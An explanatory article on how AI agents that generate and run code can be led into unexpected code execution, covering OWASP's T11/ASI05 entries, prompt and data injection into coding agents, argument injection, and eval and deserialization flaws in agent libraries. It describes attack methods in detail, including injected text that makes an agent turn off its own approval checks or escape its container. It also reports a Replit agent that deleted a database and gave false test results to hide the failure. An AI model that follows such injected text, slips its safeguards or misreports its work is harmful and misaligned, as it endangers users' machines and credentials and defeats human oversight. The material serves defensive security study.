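# Unexpected code execution by AI agents that generate and run code

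## What is unexpected code execution?

Unexpected code execution is a security failure in which an AI agent runs code that its operator never meant it to run. Often an outsider causes it by placing text where the agent will read it, which lets the outsider run a program of their choosing on someone else's computer. Security engineers call that outcome remote code execution (RCE). They feared it long before AI agents existed, because an attacker who can run code on a machine can usually do anything that the account running the code is allowed to do. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, lists the agent version as threat T11 in *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, and as ASI05 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), published on December 9.

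### How an agent comes to run code

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions until a task is done. The program sends the model the task and a description of the available actions. The model writes back an action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to a running record, and sends the whole record back to the model for the next choice. During the task, the model gets information about the outside world only through that record.

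An agent's actions take two forms. A tool call is a structured request, usually a tool name with typed arguments, such as the name of a weather function and a city. A developer wrote the function in advance, and the model only supplies the arguments. A code action is a program or shell command that the model writes and the surrounding software then executes. A shell is a program that accepts typed commands, such as "copy this file" or "start that program". An interpreter, such as Python's, reads source code and runs it immediately. Tool calls and code actions overlap, since many agents have a tool whose only argument is a Python program.

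Developers like code actions because a few lines of Python can sort ten thousand rows in a way that no prebuilt tool supports. OWASP counts writing and running code among the ordinary built-in abilities of agents. The drawback is that the agent now contains an executor, meaning any component that turns text or data into running code. Shells and interpreters are the obvious executors, but some template engines and file loaders are executors too.

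Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker never has to interact with the agent directly. OWASP traces the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of files from strangers all reach the model in the same input. A developer can label a file as data, but the label is also text, and the model is not guaranteed to follow it.

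### One bad cell in a spreadsheet

Suppose a company runs an agent on one of its servers to help staff with documents. Someone in accounts uploads a supplier's spreadsheet and asks for a summary. The spreadsheet has four hundred rows of invoice figures, but one cell far down a comments column contains an instruction, in ordinary English, to collect the settings stored on the machine and send them to a certain web address before summarising.

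The agent opens the file, and the rows go into the model's record next to the employee's request. The model writes a Python program to add up the invoices. If the injection works, the program also reads the server's settings and sends them out. The agent passes the program to the Python interpreter, which runs any valid program it receives. The program runs under the agent's account, so it can open any file that account can open and read the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the company gave the agent for its work. The employee still gets a correct summary, but the program has also sent the key to the invoice database to the supplier, or to whoever tampered with the supplier's file.

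Classic RCE tends to depend on a programming bug, such as a server writing past the end of a block of memory, and the remedy is to fix the bug. Here every component worked as intended. The file reader read a file, and the interpreter ran a program. An ordinary accounting package would have stored the sentence in its cell without acting on it. Snyk, a security company, makes the same diagnosis in a training example about a fictional repair agent, FixMePilot. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the software that isolates the agent, because the agent treats untrusted text as instructions and can run commands without any check.

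The attack has four links, and it needs all of them.

One is untrusted content, here the supplier's cell. It could also be a bug report, a web page or the output of another tool. An operator can rarely remove it, because the agent's main purpose is to read other people's material.

Developers also tend to trust model output because they wrote the prompt and chose the model, but once the model's context includes a stranger's text, the output may reflect that stranger's intentions. Velida, in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, describes a small health-data agent that treats every argument the model supplies as untrusted. If a "date" does not parse as a date, it never reaches the database.

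That output can run as code only because the agent has something to execute it. Velida's agent has no shell or interpreter. Its model can choose among twelve read-only functions, compiled before the agent starts, but cannot add others. The bad cell in our example could not make this agent run a new program, though it could still make it retrieve the wrong records, and data theft through prompt injection remains a concern for Velida.

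Authority is what the running code can reach. Without network access and credentials, the same Python would still add up the invoices but would fail to steal anything. Security people call a component with more privileges than the person steering it a confused deputy. OWASP applies the term to agents that run database queries an attacker could not have run directly. The supplier in the example has no account on the company's server, but the supplier's sentence still ran with the server's permissions.

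Preventing any one of these steps stops this particular attack, but some defenses are much more reliable than others. If the model ignores the cell nine times in ten, the attack can still succeed the tenth time, whereas keeping the credential off the machine prevents its theft every time.

### What OWASP puts under T11 and ASI05

Version 1.1 of the threats guide, from December 2025, lists seventeen threats. OWASP defines T11, "Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks", as attackers exploiting the execution of AI-generated code in agentic applications, with unsafe code, privilege escalation or outright compromise of the system as the result. Three scenarios illustrate it:

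1. An attacker manipulates an agent that manages servers into generating Terraform scripts, files that describe cloud infrastructure, with hidden commands that extract secrets and disable logging.
2. A workflow automation system executes AI-generated scripts that contain backdoors, bypassing security validation and giving the attacker unauthorised control.
3. An attacker exploits ambiguities of language to make an email agent leak sensitive messages over POP3, an old protocol for fetching mail.

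Each scenario is one sentence long and identifies neither a victim nor the agent that was attacked, so the scenarios are useful as illustrations but weak as evidence. The Terraform and workflow cases fit the four links well. The email case is odd because fetching mail is a mail tool's normal function, and nothing in the scenario requires the agent to have written or run a program.

ASI05 came out alongside the revised guide. In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call version 1.1 a minor update that aligns the guide with the new list. They characterise ASI05 as natural-language paths to remote code execution and use an attack on AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, as their example. The short definition in Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026) covers three mechanisms when crafted prompts or poisoned inputs trigger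 them: unsafe code generation, deserialization (rebuilding program objects from stored or transmitted data, which in some formats can run code) and shell execution.

The examples under the heading are more varied than that. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05*, a security vendor's summary, gives four patterns. A definition that Adversa AI, another vendor, quotes adds unsanctioned package installs. OWASP's seven prevention guidelines, which Velida reproduces, single out eval, a function that runs a string of text as code, and mention unsafe evaluators in agent memory. Sorted by origin and executor, they look like this:

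| Pattern | Where the code comes from | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands in a reflected prompt | The attacker's words, which the agent passes along | A shell |
| Hallucinated code with a hidden flaw or backdoor | The model | An interpreter, or the finished application later on |
| Unsafe deserialization | A data object the agent generated | The component that rebuilds the object |
| Multi-tool chain | Several legitimate tools used in sequence | Whichever tool in the chain can run code |
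| Unsanctioned package install | Whoever wrote the package | The installer, or the program that loads the package |
| Eval on untrusted text | A prompt, or the agent's stored memory | The language's own interpreter |

Adversa AI explains "unexpected" code as code that the system's designers never intended. The designers of the spreadsheet agent intended it to run Python but could not have known in advance what code it would run. Identifying unexpected code therefore requires comparing the program with the task, since the fact that code ran is not evidence of a problem. An agent summarizing invoices has reason to add them up, but not to read the server's settings. The interpreter doesn't make this comparison, so it has to be made elsewhere.

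ASI05 builds on prompt injection and improper output handling, two entries in OWASP's older list for applications that use language models. Prompt injection gets the instruction into the model. Sotiropoulos defines improper output handling as inadequate validation of a model's output before another component uses it, which lets the resulting program reach the interpreter unchecked. An agent connects these two steps by itself, and can do so across a long chain of tools.

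Improper output handling has since dropped in the rankings. OWASP (2026) dates the new edition of the older list to August 3, 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's review that quotes the document, reports that the entry fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop of any entry. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also puts it last. The drop is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. A community vote determines three quarters of the ranking, and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents determines the rest. According to Invicti, the entry fell because other risks became more urgent, while its scope grew to include terminals and coding tools that act on control codes in a model's output. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too many tools and permissions, rose from sixth to third in the same edition. The ranking also covers models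 as components inside applications, while the separate agentic list covers models that act with tools and memory of their own, so the lower rank for improper output handling doesn't show how often agents run an attacker's code.

### Where tool misuse ends

The agentic list has a related entry, ASI02, for agents that misuse tools they are allowed to use. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts requests like "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words an input so that the agent counts valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email tool to send the affected data to an outside address. Every step stays within policy, and no new program runs.

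ASI05 concerns a different kind of damage. In the wording that Velida repeats, it covers execution that leads to the compromise of a host or container, to persistence, or to escape from a sandbox. The host is the machine the code runs on. A container is a package that keeps a program and its files apart from the rest of the machine, and a sandbox is any environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials running code can reach. Persistence means the attacker's code remains after the task that let it in has ended. With Snyk's hypothetical agent, changing one file is enough to achieve this. The attacker's script alters a helper file in the project's tests, and the next routine test run executes the attacker's code again.

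OWASP separates tool misuse (ASI02) from unexpected code execution (ASI05) because the defences differ. A company can limit an email tool to internal addresses, and the limit holds as long as the agent has to go through the tool. Code running on the server can bypass the tool by opening its own network connection, so the operating system or the surrounding network has to enforce the limit. The bad cell in the spreadsheet example falls under ASI02 if the agent has an email tool but no interpreter, and under ASI05 if it has an interpreter.

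Tool misuse (T2 in OWASP's guide) and unexpected code execution (T11) are hard to distinguish when the permitted tool is a shell. One of the guide's tool misuse scenarios is a prompt injection that leads an agent to execute a malicious command through a shell tool. The guide partly reflects this overlap by describing code generation as an area of tool misuse that needs more attention. What the attacker can do next is a better test than the label. If the attacker is limited to what the tool's functions allow, the case is misuse, but if they can run any program, the operator has a code execution problem regardless of how the guide classifies it.

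### When nobody is attacking

Suppose instead that the spreadsheet has no bad cell. The model ends its Python script with a step to clean up temporary files, but it gets a path wrong and the script deletes the company's invoice archive. The same executor runs the code with the same authority as before, and the damage may be worse. But no outsider wrote anything, so this is not remote code execution in any normal sense.

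T11's definition reflects that difference because it starts from attackers. ASI05 is looser and includes hallucinated code among its patterns. Velida, following OWASP's wording, speaks of "unexpected or adversarial" execution and connects it to vibe coding, in which people run or ship generated code without fully reviewing it. One-line summaries also differ on whether an attacker is necessary. Sotiropoulos requires a crafted prompt or a poisoned input, while TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agents generating or executing unsafe code without proper isolation or review, and doesn't mention an attacker.

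Sources classify one well-known accident differently. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a real database and then produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP's threats guide lists this under supply chain attacks, although the causes it gives are poor separation between test and production, tools without a sandbox, and unvalidated execution of prompts. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put it under ASI10, rogue agents. Judging by the listed causes, ASI05 would fit at least as well.

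There is a fair case for keeping mistakes and attacks under one heading. A sandbox that keeps an attacker's program away from the archive also keeps a badly written one away, and an operator restoring from backup may not care much which of them caused the damage. Some cases also start as one and become the other. The word "backdoor" implies that somebody knows the opening is there, so if a model writes one by accident, it is an ordinary vulnerability until an attacker finds it, and remote code execution (RCE) once the attacker uses it.

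Grouping attacks with the model's own mistakes causes problems for prevention and measurement. Screening files for hidden instructions does not prevent a mistake such as a wrong file path. An attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's defined goal, does not apply to runs without an attack. A team that counts both kinds of failure together cannot tell whether it needs a model that resists attacks better or one that writes better code.

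## How does text an agent reads become a shell command?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error reported as issue 8 of a public project. The agent fetches the issue and its comments and adds them to the model's context. The model then calls a shell tool, whose main argument is a line of text to run. The agent may check that line against a list of permitted commands or ask the developer to approve it. If the line is allowed, the shell runs it under the developer's account.

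That account is valuable to an attacker. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) points out that coding agents run where source code, cloud credentials, browser sessions and the right to publish packages are often found close together. A command that began as a comment on issue 8 can use all of these unless something restricts the shell.

Besides comments, rule files and file names can also carry an attacker's instructions into the record. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight widely used coding agents and found at least one opening for indirect prompt injection in each. Every agent loaded rule files, which are notes in the project folder about how the agent should behave, and seven of the eight did so without notifying the user. Three agents also put a listing of the project's folders into every prompt. A project that borrows code from an attacker's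 repository also takes its file names, which can contain instructions, and those three agents would receive them even if nobody opened the files.

Text an agent reads can lead to a shell command in three ways. It can persuade the model to issue the attacker's command. It can carry forged details about who wrote a message, so that the model treats a stranger's suggestion as a maintainer's. Or it can become an argument that looks harmless to the agent but that a command-line program reads as an option, a problem called argument injection. Of the three, only argument injection is an ordinary programming bug with a standard fix.

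### Persuading the model

The AutoGPT attack that OWASP cites for ASI05 worked by getting the model to follow instructions hidden in a web page. Sotiropoulos identifies it as the attack described in Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023). AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop and could browse web pages, write files and run Python. The researchers asked it to summarise a page they controlled, where they had put the instructions in text that human visitors could not see.

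GPT-4 was easy to persuade but did not copy code reliably. AutoGPT usually gave it a summary of each page instead of the page itself, and the summary did not preserve the attacker's exact code. Positive Security found two places where its wording survived the summary, and after about a day of refinement the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Plain orders that named AutoGPT's commands worked better than elaborate pretexts. When the page claimed that its contents were encoded and offered a script to decode them, GPT-4 tended to ignore the script and write its own. In Sotiropoulos's retelling, the page asks the agent to download and run a script "to continue testing", which is closer to the pretexts that Positive Security abandoned.

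GPT-4 sometimes rewrote code that passed downloaded text to eval, but it never objected when the researchers sent the same download to Python in another way. They concluded that the model had learned eval's bad reputation from its training data and had no deeper understanding of the danger.

By default, AutoGPT's user had to approve each command. The user could also approve several steps in advance, on the strength of a printed plan that AutoGPT often didn't follow. Once the attacker's code was running, it could get out of the container in copies that users had built themselves from the project's repository. There the container could write to its own configuration file, so the code changed that file and reached the host when the user next restarted AutoGPT. Version 0.4.3 closed this escape. Positive Security lists the prompt injection as affecting all versions. (A later AutoGPT flaw, OSV's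 *CVE-2026-24780*, is unrelated: any logged-in user could run a component that was supposed to be disabled, with no need to fool a model.)

Stock attacks now work much less often on models. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 ordinary injected instructions from an existing benchmark on an agent using GPT-5.2, and 0.2% succeeded. But in *BrokenClaw Part 6*, veganmosfet (2026) got GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to run untrusted code in an agent called OpenClaw after the agent fetched a web page. Results from a ready-made set of attacks are weak evidence about what an attacker could do by tailoring the text to one model and one agent, as the AutoGPT researchers spent a day doing.

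### From a request to a running command

When text persuades a model to act, the model only produces a request, which the agent's program must then carry out. Lee and colleagues mostly studied this second step. Four of their eight agents were extensions for the code editor VS Code, and the other four were built into their own editors. The researchers placed a proxy between each agent and its model to read their messages. They sent prompts designed to trigger each kind of tool, watched how the agent's settings changed, and studied the program code, reverse engineering it where the vendor had not published it. Two agents ran partly on the vendor's servers, and the researchers could only observe the behaviour of those parts from outside.

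The researchers found 15 security issues and tried to chain them into complete attacks, counting only chains that needed no user approval. Five of the eight agents ran commands the attacker chose, and four leaked files from anywhere on the machine. The user did have to start the process, for example by asking the agent to read a web page.

One of the five agents, which the researchers call A1, asked for approval before running commands but let the model edit project files without asking. One of those files contained the setting that turned approvals on or off. So the attacker used text on a web page to make the model turn approvals off and then run the command.

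Another, A3, let the model decide whether a command needed the user's approval. The model gave its answer in a field of the same request that contained the command. An instruction in a file name told the model to answer no, and the program acted on that answer. Because the model making this decision also reads the attacker's text, whatever persuades it to issue a command can also persuade it to skip approval. A7 had a simpler weakness in that it required no approval by default.

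Turning a tool off didn't always stop an agent from running it. Two agents ran tools that should have been unavailable because their programs executed any correctly formatted request. Anthropic's interface also contributed by passing on requests for tools that the agent had never offered, while the interfaces for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models rejected them. An agent can fix this by checking each tool name itself before acting.

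*Takedown*, from September 2025, withheld the names and versions of the products while vendors dealt with the reports. Its figure of five out of eight shows how common weak checks were then, but not how many current agents have them. It also doesn't show how often a model would comply with a given attack, because the researchers demonstrated attack chains and did not count failed attempts.

### Forging the sender

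A careful developer might tell the agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer suggested. This is normally safe, because GitHub's tools return each comment with its author's name, and a commenter cannot change that field. Choi and colleagues confirmed that the coding agents they tested generally refused commands from unknown commenters when told to follow the maintainer.

The researchers then posted a comment whose text imitated the end of one comment and the start of another, with a maintainer named as the author of the second. A conventional program that parses the tool's output finds one comment by a stranger, but the model may read it as two and attribute the forged one to the maintainer. They call this agent data injection.

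The paper's notation shows how this attack differs from ordinary injection. It uses I for the instructions, T for the trusted data (author names, sender addresses and the history of tool calls), U for the untrusted data (message bodies) and A for the attacker's text. The attacker can only add A to U.

- Ordinary injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U). The model treats the attacker's text as an instruction.
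- Data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U). The model treats the attacker's text as a trusted fact.

Under data injection, the agent keeps doing what the user asked but relies on a false fact, so there are no suspicious instructions for a filter to detect.

Older injection attacks on databases and web pages also relied on punctuation that ends one field and begins another. Programmers defeated them by escaping the attacker's punctuation, which marks it as part of the text. A parser follows that marking every time, but a model recognises structure by rough resemblance. When the researchers forged fields for GPT-5.2 with escaped quotation marks, 41.8% of attempts succeeded. When they used dollar signs instead, which no parser would accept, 38.8% succeeded. Imitating a complete record mattered more than using the right punctuation. Across the six models they tested, complete forgeries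 succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for fragments.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three ask for approval before they run a shell command. But in the Claude Code demonstration, the approval message described the command as installing a package "as suggested by maintainer", so the developer was checking the model's mistaken account of events.

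A second version of the attack forged the agent's own history. The attacker proposed a malicious change to a project and put a fake tool call in its description, with a fake result showing a harmless edit. The agents merged the change as if they had already inspected it. Merging didn't run any shell command from the attacker, but it put the attacker's code in the project, where somebody could run it later.

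The success rates above come from separate tests, not from tests of these three products. They cover 112 cases in JSON, a common format for tool results. On 45 cases built from lists of web page elements, the six models returned the attacker's data 33.3% to 100% of the time. The researchers also tested a complete agent using GPT-5.2 on simulated email, banking, chat and travel tasks, where 49.1% of 108 data injection attacks succeeded, compared with the 0.2% for ordinary instructions. These tests show that models often mistake who wrote something, but none of them counted shell commands. The demonstrations on the three coding agents show that this mistake can lead to a running command, but not how often it does.

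Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and the paper mentions no fix from any of them.

### When a search term becomes an option

Command-line programs take options as well as data, and by convention an option begins with a hyphen. A program that expects a file name may therefore treat a word that begins with a hyphen as an option that changes its behaviour.

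Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a file-search tool called find_by_name, which passed a pattern from the model to a search program called fd. That program has an option for running another program on each file it finds. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, showed that an attacker could put this option in the pattern. Antigravity also let the agent create files in the project, so the injected text made the model write a script and then search for it, and the search ran the script.

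The attacker still needed a hostile comment in a source file to get the model to make the two calls, but argument injection let the attack bypass Antigravity's controls. Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, ran shell commands in a sandbox, limited network access and blocked writes outside the project. But Antigravity classed the search as a built-in tool and ran it before any of those restrictions applied. Lisichkin confirmed that the attack worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, so even the most cautious settings didn't protect users from it.

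The tool accepted any text as a pattern and left out the separator, a pair of hyphens on their own, that tells a program like fd that no more options follow. Checking the pattern and adding the separator are small fixes. Lisichkin reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and Google marked it as fixed on February 28. The Hacker News' *Google Patches Antigravity IDE Flaw* (2026) covered it in April, after the researcher had published the details.

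Codex had a related weakness. According to Cohen and colleagues, it treated "git show" as safe because the name suggests that it only displays things, but certain arguments make it do more. An operator who approves a command by name therefore also approves all its options. OpenAI patched the weakness in version 0.95.0.

### Where quoting helps

Shell injection is a familiar way for text to become a command, and programmers know how to prevent it. A shell gives some characters special meanings. A semicolon, for instance, separates one command from the next. If a program builds a command by pasting in a file name, a file name that contains a semicolon can add a second command.

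The program can quote the file name, which makes the shell treat it as plain text. Or it can bypass the shell and give the operating system a list, with the name of the program to run first and each argument as a separate item. Either way, a semicolon remains part of the file name.

Neither quoting nor passing arguments as a list helps when an attacker has persuaded the model to run a command, or when the model has believed a message forged in a maintainer's name. In those attacks the attacker supplies the whole command and the model submits it as one, so there is no inserted fragment to quote. Passing the command as a list would still run the same harmful program with the same arguments. Quoting the entire line would stop the attack, but it would also stop every legitimate command.

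Argument injection gets past both methods too, and it appears to have done so in the Antigravity case. Lisichkin found that spaces inside the pattern stayed ordinary spaces, which suggests that the pattern reached fd as a single argument. The attack still worked because fd treats an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. Only the separator, or a check on the pattern, prevents this.

Special characters can defeat an agent's check on commands if the check doesn't separate commands the same way the shell does. In four of the agents that Lee and colleagues examined, the check recognised some special characters and missed others, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. One of these agents missed line breaks, and another missed the notation for running one command inside another. A4's check was cruder. It accepted any line that contained the name of a permitted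 command, so an attacker could put one in a comment, which the shell ignores. Two other agents asked the user whenever a special character appeared, which is more annoying for the user but much harder to implement incorrectly. Positive Security had warned about AutoGPT's command lists in 2023, arguing that nobody could filter commands reliably while allowing the shell's full syntax.

### What vendors have fixed

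Vendors have so far fixed several vulnerabilities in the programs around the model, but they have not stopped attacks that depend on how a model reads its input.

| Flaw | Where it was | Status when the source published |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | AutoGPT | Fixed in version 0.4.3 |
| Search pattern read as an option | Antigravity's file search | Fixed February 28, 2026 |
| Command trusted by its name | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
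| Special characters missed by the check | Two unnamed agents in *Takedown* | Fixed, with public vulnerability numbers |
| Ten other issues in *Takedown* | Four unnamed agents | Reported to vendors |
| Forged authors and tool results | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Acknowledged, no fix mentioned |
| Instructions on a web page | AutoGPT | Affects all versions |

*Takedown* lists the remaining three of its 15 issues as duplicates of reports that vendors already had, but its text gives the number of duplicates as two.

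Persuasion remains a problem because the model receives instructions and data in one input. Forged metadata is a further problem because it could fool even a model that never mistook data for an instruction. It also gets past filters built for ordinary injection. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected text, flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks but none of the 108 forgeries. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request let 94 of the 108 through, which makes sense because the actions did match.

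One defence in Choi and colleagues' tests, the strict version of a system called CaMeL, stopped every forgery. It uses taint tracking, which follows data from untrusted sources and blocks actions that depend on it in ways the operator's policy forbids. But the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks under CaMeL, compared with 86.5% without any defence. Adding random tags that an outsider can't guess to field names kept the completion rate at 83.3% but still let 28.7% of attacks succeed. An operator who wants a useful coding agent today has to accept that some forgeries will work, and limit what a command can reach when one does.

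Vendors also disagree with researchers about what counts as a flaw. Some told Lee and colleagues that the reported behaviour was intended and that they would not change it, largely because the user triggers the attack by asking the agent to read something. Google downgraded two later reports about Antigravity because a victim would first have to trust a repository containing hostile text. But developers routinely search the web and copy strangers' repositories, and they buy coding agents to do it for them, so both actions are part of ordinary use. Still, no vendor can promise a model that ignores every hostile sentence. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted by Willison (2025), thinks vendors are growing used to the risk because most runs go well, and are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

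## How do evaluation and deserialization calls run model output?

A developer who gives an agent a shell knows it is there. Programming languages have less conspicuous executors, often a single function call, and a developer can acquire one just by installing a library. Python has two that turn up constantly in agent software:

```python
eval("2 + 3")             # returns 5
eval("len('invoice')")    # calls the function len, returns 7
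exec("total = 2 + 3")     # creates a variable named total
```

The first function, eval, works out the value of one expression. The second, exec, runs whole statements, so it accepts a program of any length. Both are harmless with text the developer wrote. The second line of the example is worrying when the text comes from a stranger, because an expression can call functions, and some functions delete files or start other programs. The code also runs inside the process that made the call, with access to that process's memory, files and passwords.

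Deserialization can have the same effect. To save an object or send it over a network, a program turns it into text or bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the object from them. Rebuilding a list of two prices from the text "[4.5, 7]" only requires reading the text. Rebuilding a more complicated object can require calling functions, and some formats let the data specify which ones, so whoever wrote the data can choose what runs.

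### From a question to a chart

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people query a database in ordinary English. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) traces a user's question through the library to exec:

1. The library puts the question into a prompt, and a model writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases.
2. The library runs the query and gets back a table.
3. A second prompt asks the model for Python code that draws a chart of the table. This prompt includes the user's question, the SQL query and the types of the columns.
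4. The library extracts the code from the model's reply and passes it to exec.

Charts were on by default, so the last two steps ran even for developers who only wanted answers from a database. JFrog's researchers were looking for an attack on the database and were surprised to find exec in the charting feature.

The SQL step blocked the researchers' first attempt. They told the model to drop its instructions and laugh, and it did, but its output was not valid SQL, so the database returned an error. They then worded the question so that the model wrote a valid query containing their instruction as quoted text. SQL allows a query that only returns text, so the database accepted it, and the query carried the instruction into the charting prompt. The model added the researchers' line to the chart code, and exec ran it.

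Another researcher, Tong Liu, found the same flaw independently. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog with a guide to hardening the library. The guide protects only applications whose developers follow it.

In the Vanna attack, the person asking the question is the attacker. In a similar feature of LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, the attacker could be whoever wrote the data. LlamaIndex's query engine for pandas, Python's main library for tables, answers questions about a table by showing the model its first rows along with the question, then running the code the model writes. HiddenLayer's *LlamaIndex Vulnerability Report* (2024) describes an attacker who publishes a table with an instruction in a column heading. A user who loads the table and asks a harmless question then runs the attacker's code.

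### Why filters inside Python fail

LlamaIndex had tried to prevent this with two functions, safe_eval and safe_exec, which checked the model's code and allowed only nine libraries before calling eval or exec. One of the nine was pandas, which can load files in a format called pickle, including from a web address, and loading a pickle file can run code. The model's code could therefore pass the check with one permitted call that loaded harmful code from a file the filter never examined. HiddenLayer adds that pandas can also read and write ordinary files on the victim's machine.

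A stricter list of forbidden names would still not make eval safe, because Python code can reach functions without using their names. Suppose a developer removes the built-in functions that open files and import libraries before calling eval. Those functions are still in memory because the rest of the program uses them. Every Python value has a link to its type, every type has links to its parent types, and the common ancestor of all types keeps a list of its descendants. Code can start from any value, even the number 5, and follow these links until it reaches a type that leads back to the removed functions. A filter has to block every such route, including any that a library upgrade adds.

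PandasAI, another library for asking questions about tables, restricted keywords, functions and the environment in which the model's code ran. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, escaped this home-made sandbox by using Python's built-in features, including the links between types. The restrictions made the attack harder, because the researchers needed one trick to make the model write the code and another to get the code past the restrictions. But most of the other frameworks they examined ran the model's code without checking it.

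LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, had a function with "sanitize" in its name that cleaned up generated code before exec ran it. The function removed spaces, backticks and the word "python", which helped the code run but did nothing for security. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes what happened when the organisation asked a firm called Include Security to assess a tool it was building. Vulnerability databases listed the flaw as fixed by upgrading LangChain, but Include Security found that the developers had moved the code to an experimental package, where the attack still worked. A bot had closed three discussions of possible fixes with nothing resolved. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying alternatives.

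LlamaIndex also cited the experimental label when it replied to HiddenLayer on the day of the report. It said its policy exempts experimental code from public vulnerability numbers because the danger is already known and the documentation warns about it. The same policy exempts Evaporate, a feature in which a model reads a sample of text and writes a function to extract a field from it, and exec runs the function. A comment in Evaporate's source reads "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution." Someone who uses the finished application on a hostile web page is unlikely to have read that comment.

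### Evaluators in the plumbing

A developer who avoids generated code can still end up with an evaluator in their system. vLLM runs language models on a server and answers requests from applications. When a model makes a tool call, a parser in vLLM turns the model's text into a tool name and arguments. If the tool expects a number, the parser has to convert the characters "42" into the number 42.

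vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model, handled the standard types properly. For anything else it tried to read the value as JSON. As Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141* explains, if that failed too, the parser passed the value to eval. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for the flaw: the operator had turned on tool calling, had chosen this parser, and had a tool with a parameter whose type was missing or unfamiliar. A user who could then get the model to put Python code in that parameter could run it on the server. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM gained the parser in July 2025 and fixed it on August 20, the day the flaw became public.

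Where this evaluator ran matters more than how short-lived it was. The parser ran on the model's server before the agent received the tool call, so an approval prompt or an argument check in the agent would have come too late. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw below critical because an attacker needs a valid login. That requirement gives less protection when an agent is involved, because the agent logs in and a stranger's web page reaches the model inside the agent's own requests.

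In Langroid, another agent framework, the agent filled in a structured query plan, and one field held a calculation to perform on a table. The program passed that field to pandas' own version of eval. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a flaw that could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Although the plan had a fixed structure, a field that accepts any text and passes it to an evaluator is effectively a code action.

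OWASP's warning about evaluators in agent memory concerns the notes an agent saves in one session and loads in another. Aikido, a security vendor, lists unsafe deserialization in memory systems as an example of ASI05. If a memory tool saves each note as Python text and uses eval to turn it back into a value, text the agent picked up from a web page on Monday could run as code on Thursday, during a task that involves no web pages. Aikido doesn't name a product where this happened. The best-documented similar case is a flaw in how LangChain saved and reloaded data, including conversations.

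### Data that builds objects

Pickle, the format used in the LlamaIndex attack, is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls a function. Normally that function creates the saved object, but the file can name nearly any function that Python can import. For example, if a file names print and the word "hello", loading it displays "hello". If the file names a function that starts programs, loading it gives the file's author remote code execution. The function runs during loading, so inspecting the object afterward is too late to stop it.

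Many deserialization flaws in AI software do not involve a model's output. Ma and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face Transformers, a library for running models, where a crafted model file could run code as the library loaded it, before the model had produced any output. In LlamaIndex, however, the model's output determined which pickle file the software loaded.

LangChain's format names objects to construct and doesn't carry code. LangChain saves an object as a dictionary, which is a set of named entries. An "lc" entry marks the dictionary as a LangChain object, and other entries give the object's class (the template for building it) and the values to build it with. Ordinary data that contains an "lc" entry would look the same, so LangChain has to escape such data when saving it, but its functions dumps and dumpd didn't. Cyata (2025), the security company that reported the flaw in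 December 2025, says the omission went unnoticed for two and a half years. Its researcher had been studying the loading code, but the missing step was in the saving code.

Escaping works here, unlike with the forged GitHub comments, because a conventional parser reads the structure instead of a model.

A model's response in LangChain has fields for extra information, and prompt injection can influence their contents. Some streaming features and the chat-history feature automatically save these fields and load them again, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer never loaded an untrusted file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) identifies this use of response fields as the most common attack route.

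What an attacker could do next was limited, because LangChain only builds classes from approved packages and most of those do nothing interesting when built. Cyata found one that did. A class for connecting to Amazon's model service made a network request as soon as LangChain constructed it, to an address given in the data. The loader would also fill in values from environment variables, the settings where developers often keep keys, and it did so by default. With both, an attacker could have a key sent to their own server without ever seeing the application's replies. (OSV's text lists three approved packages, and Amazon's isn't among them. Cyata's list includes it, and the attack depends on it.)

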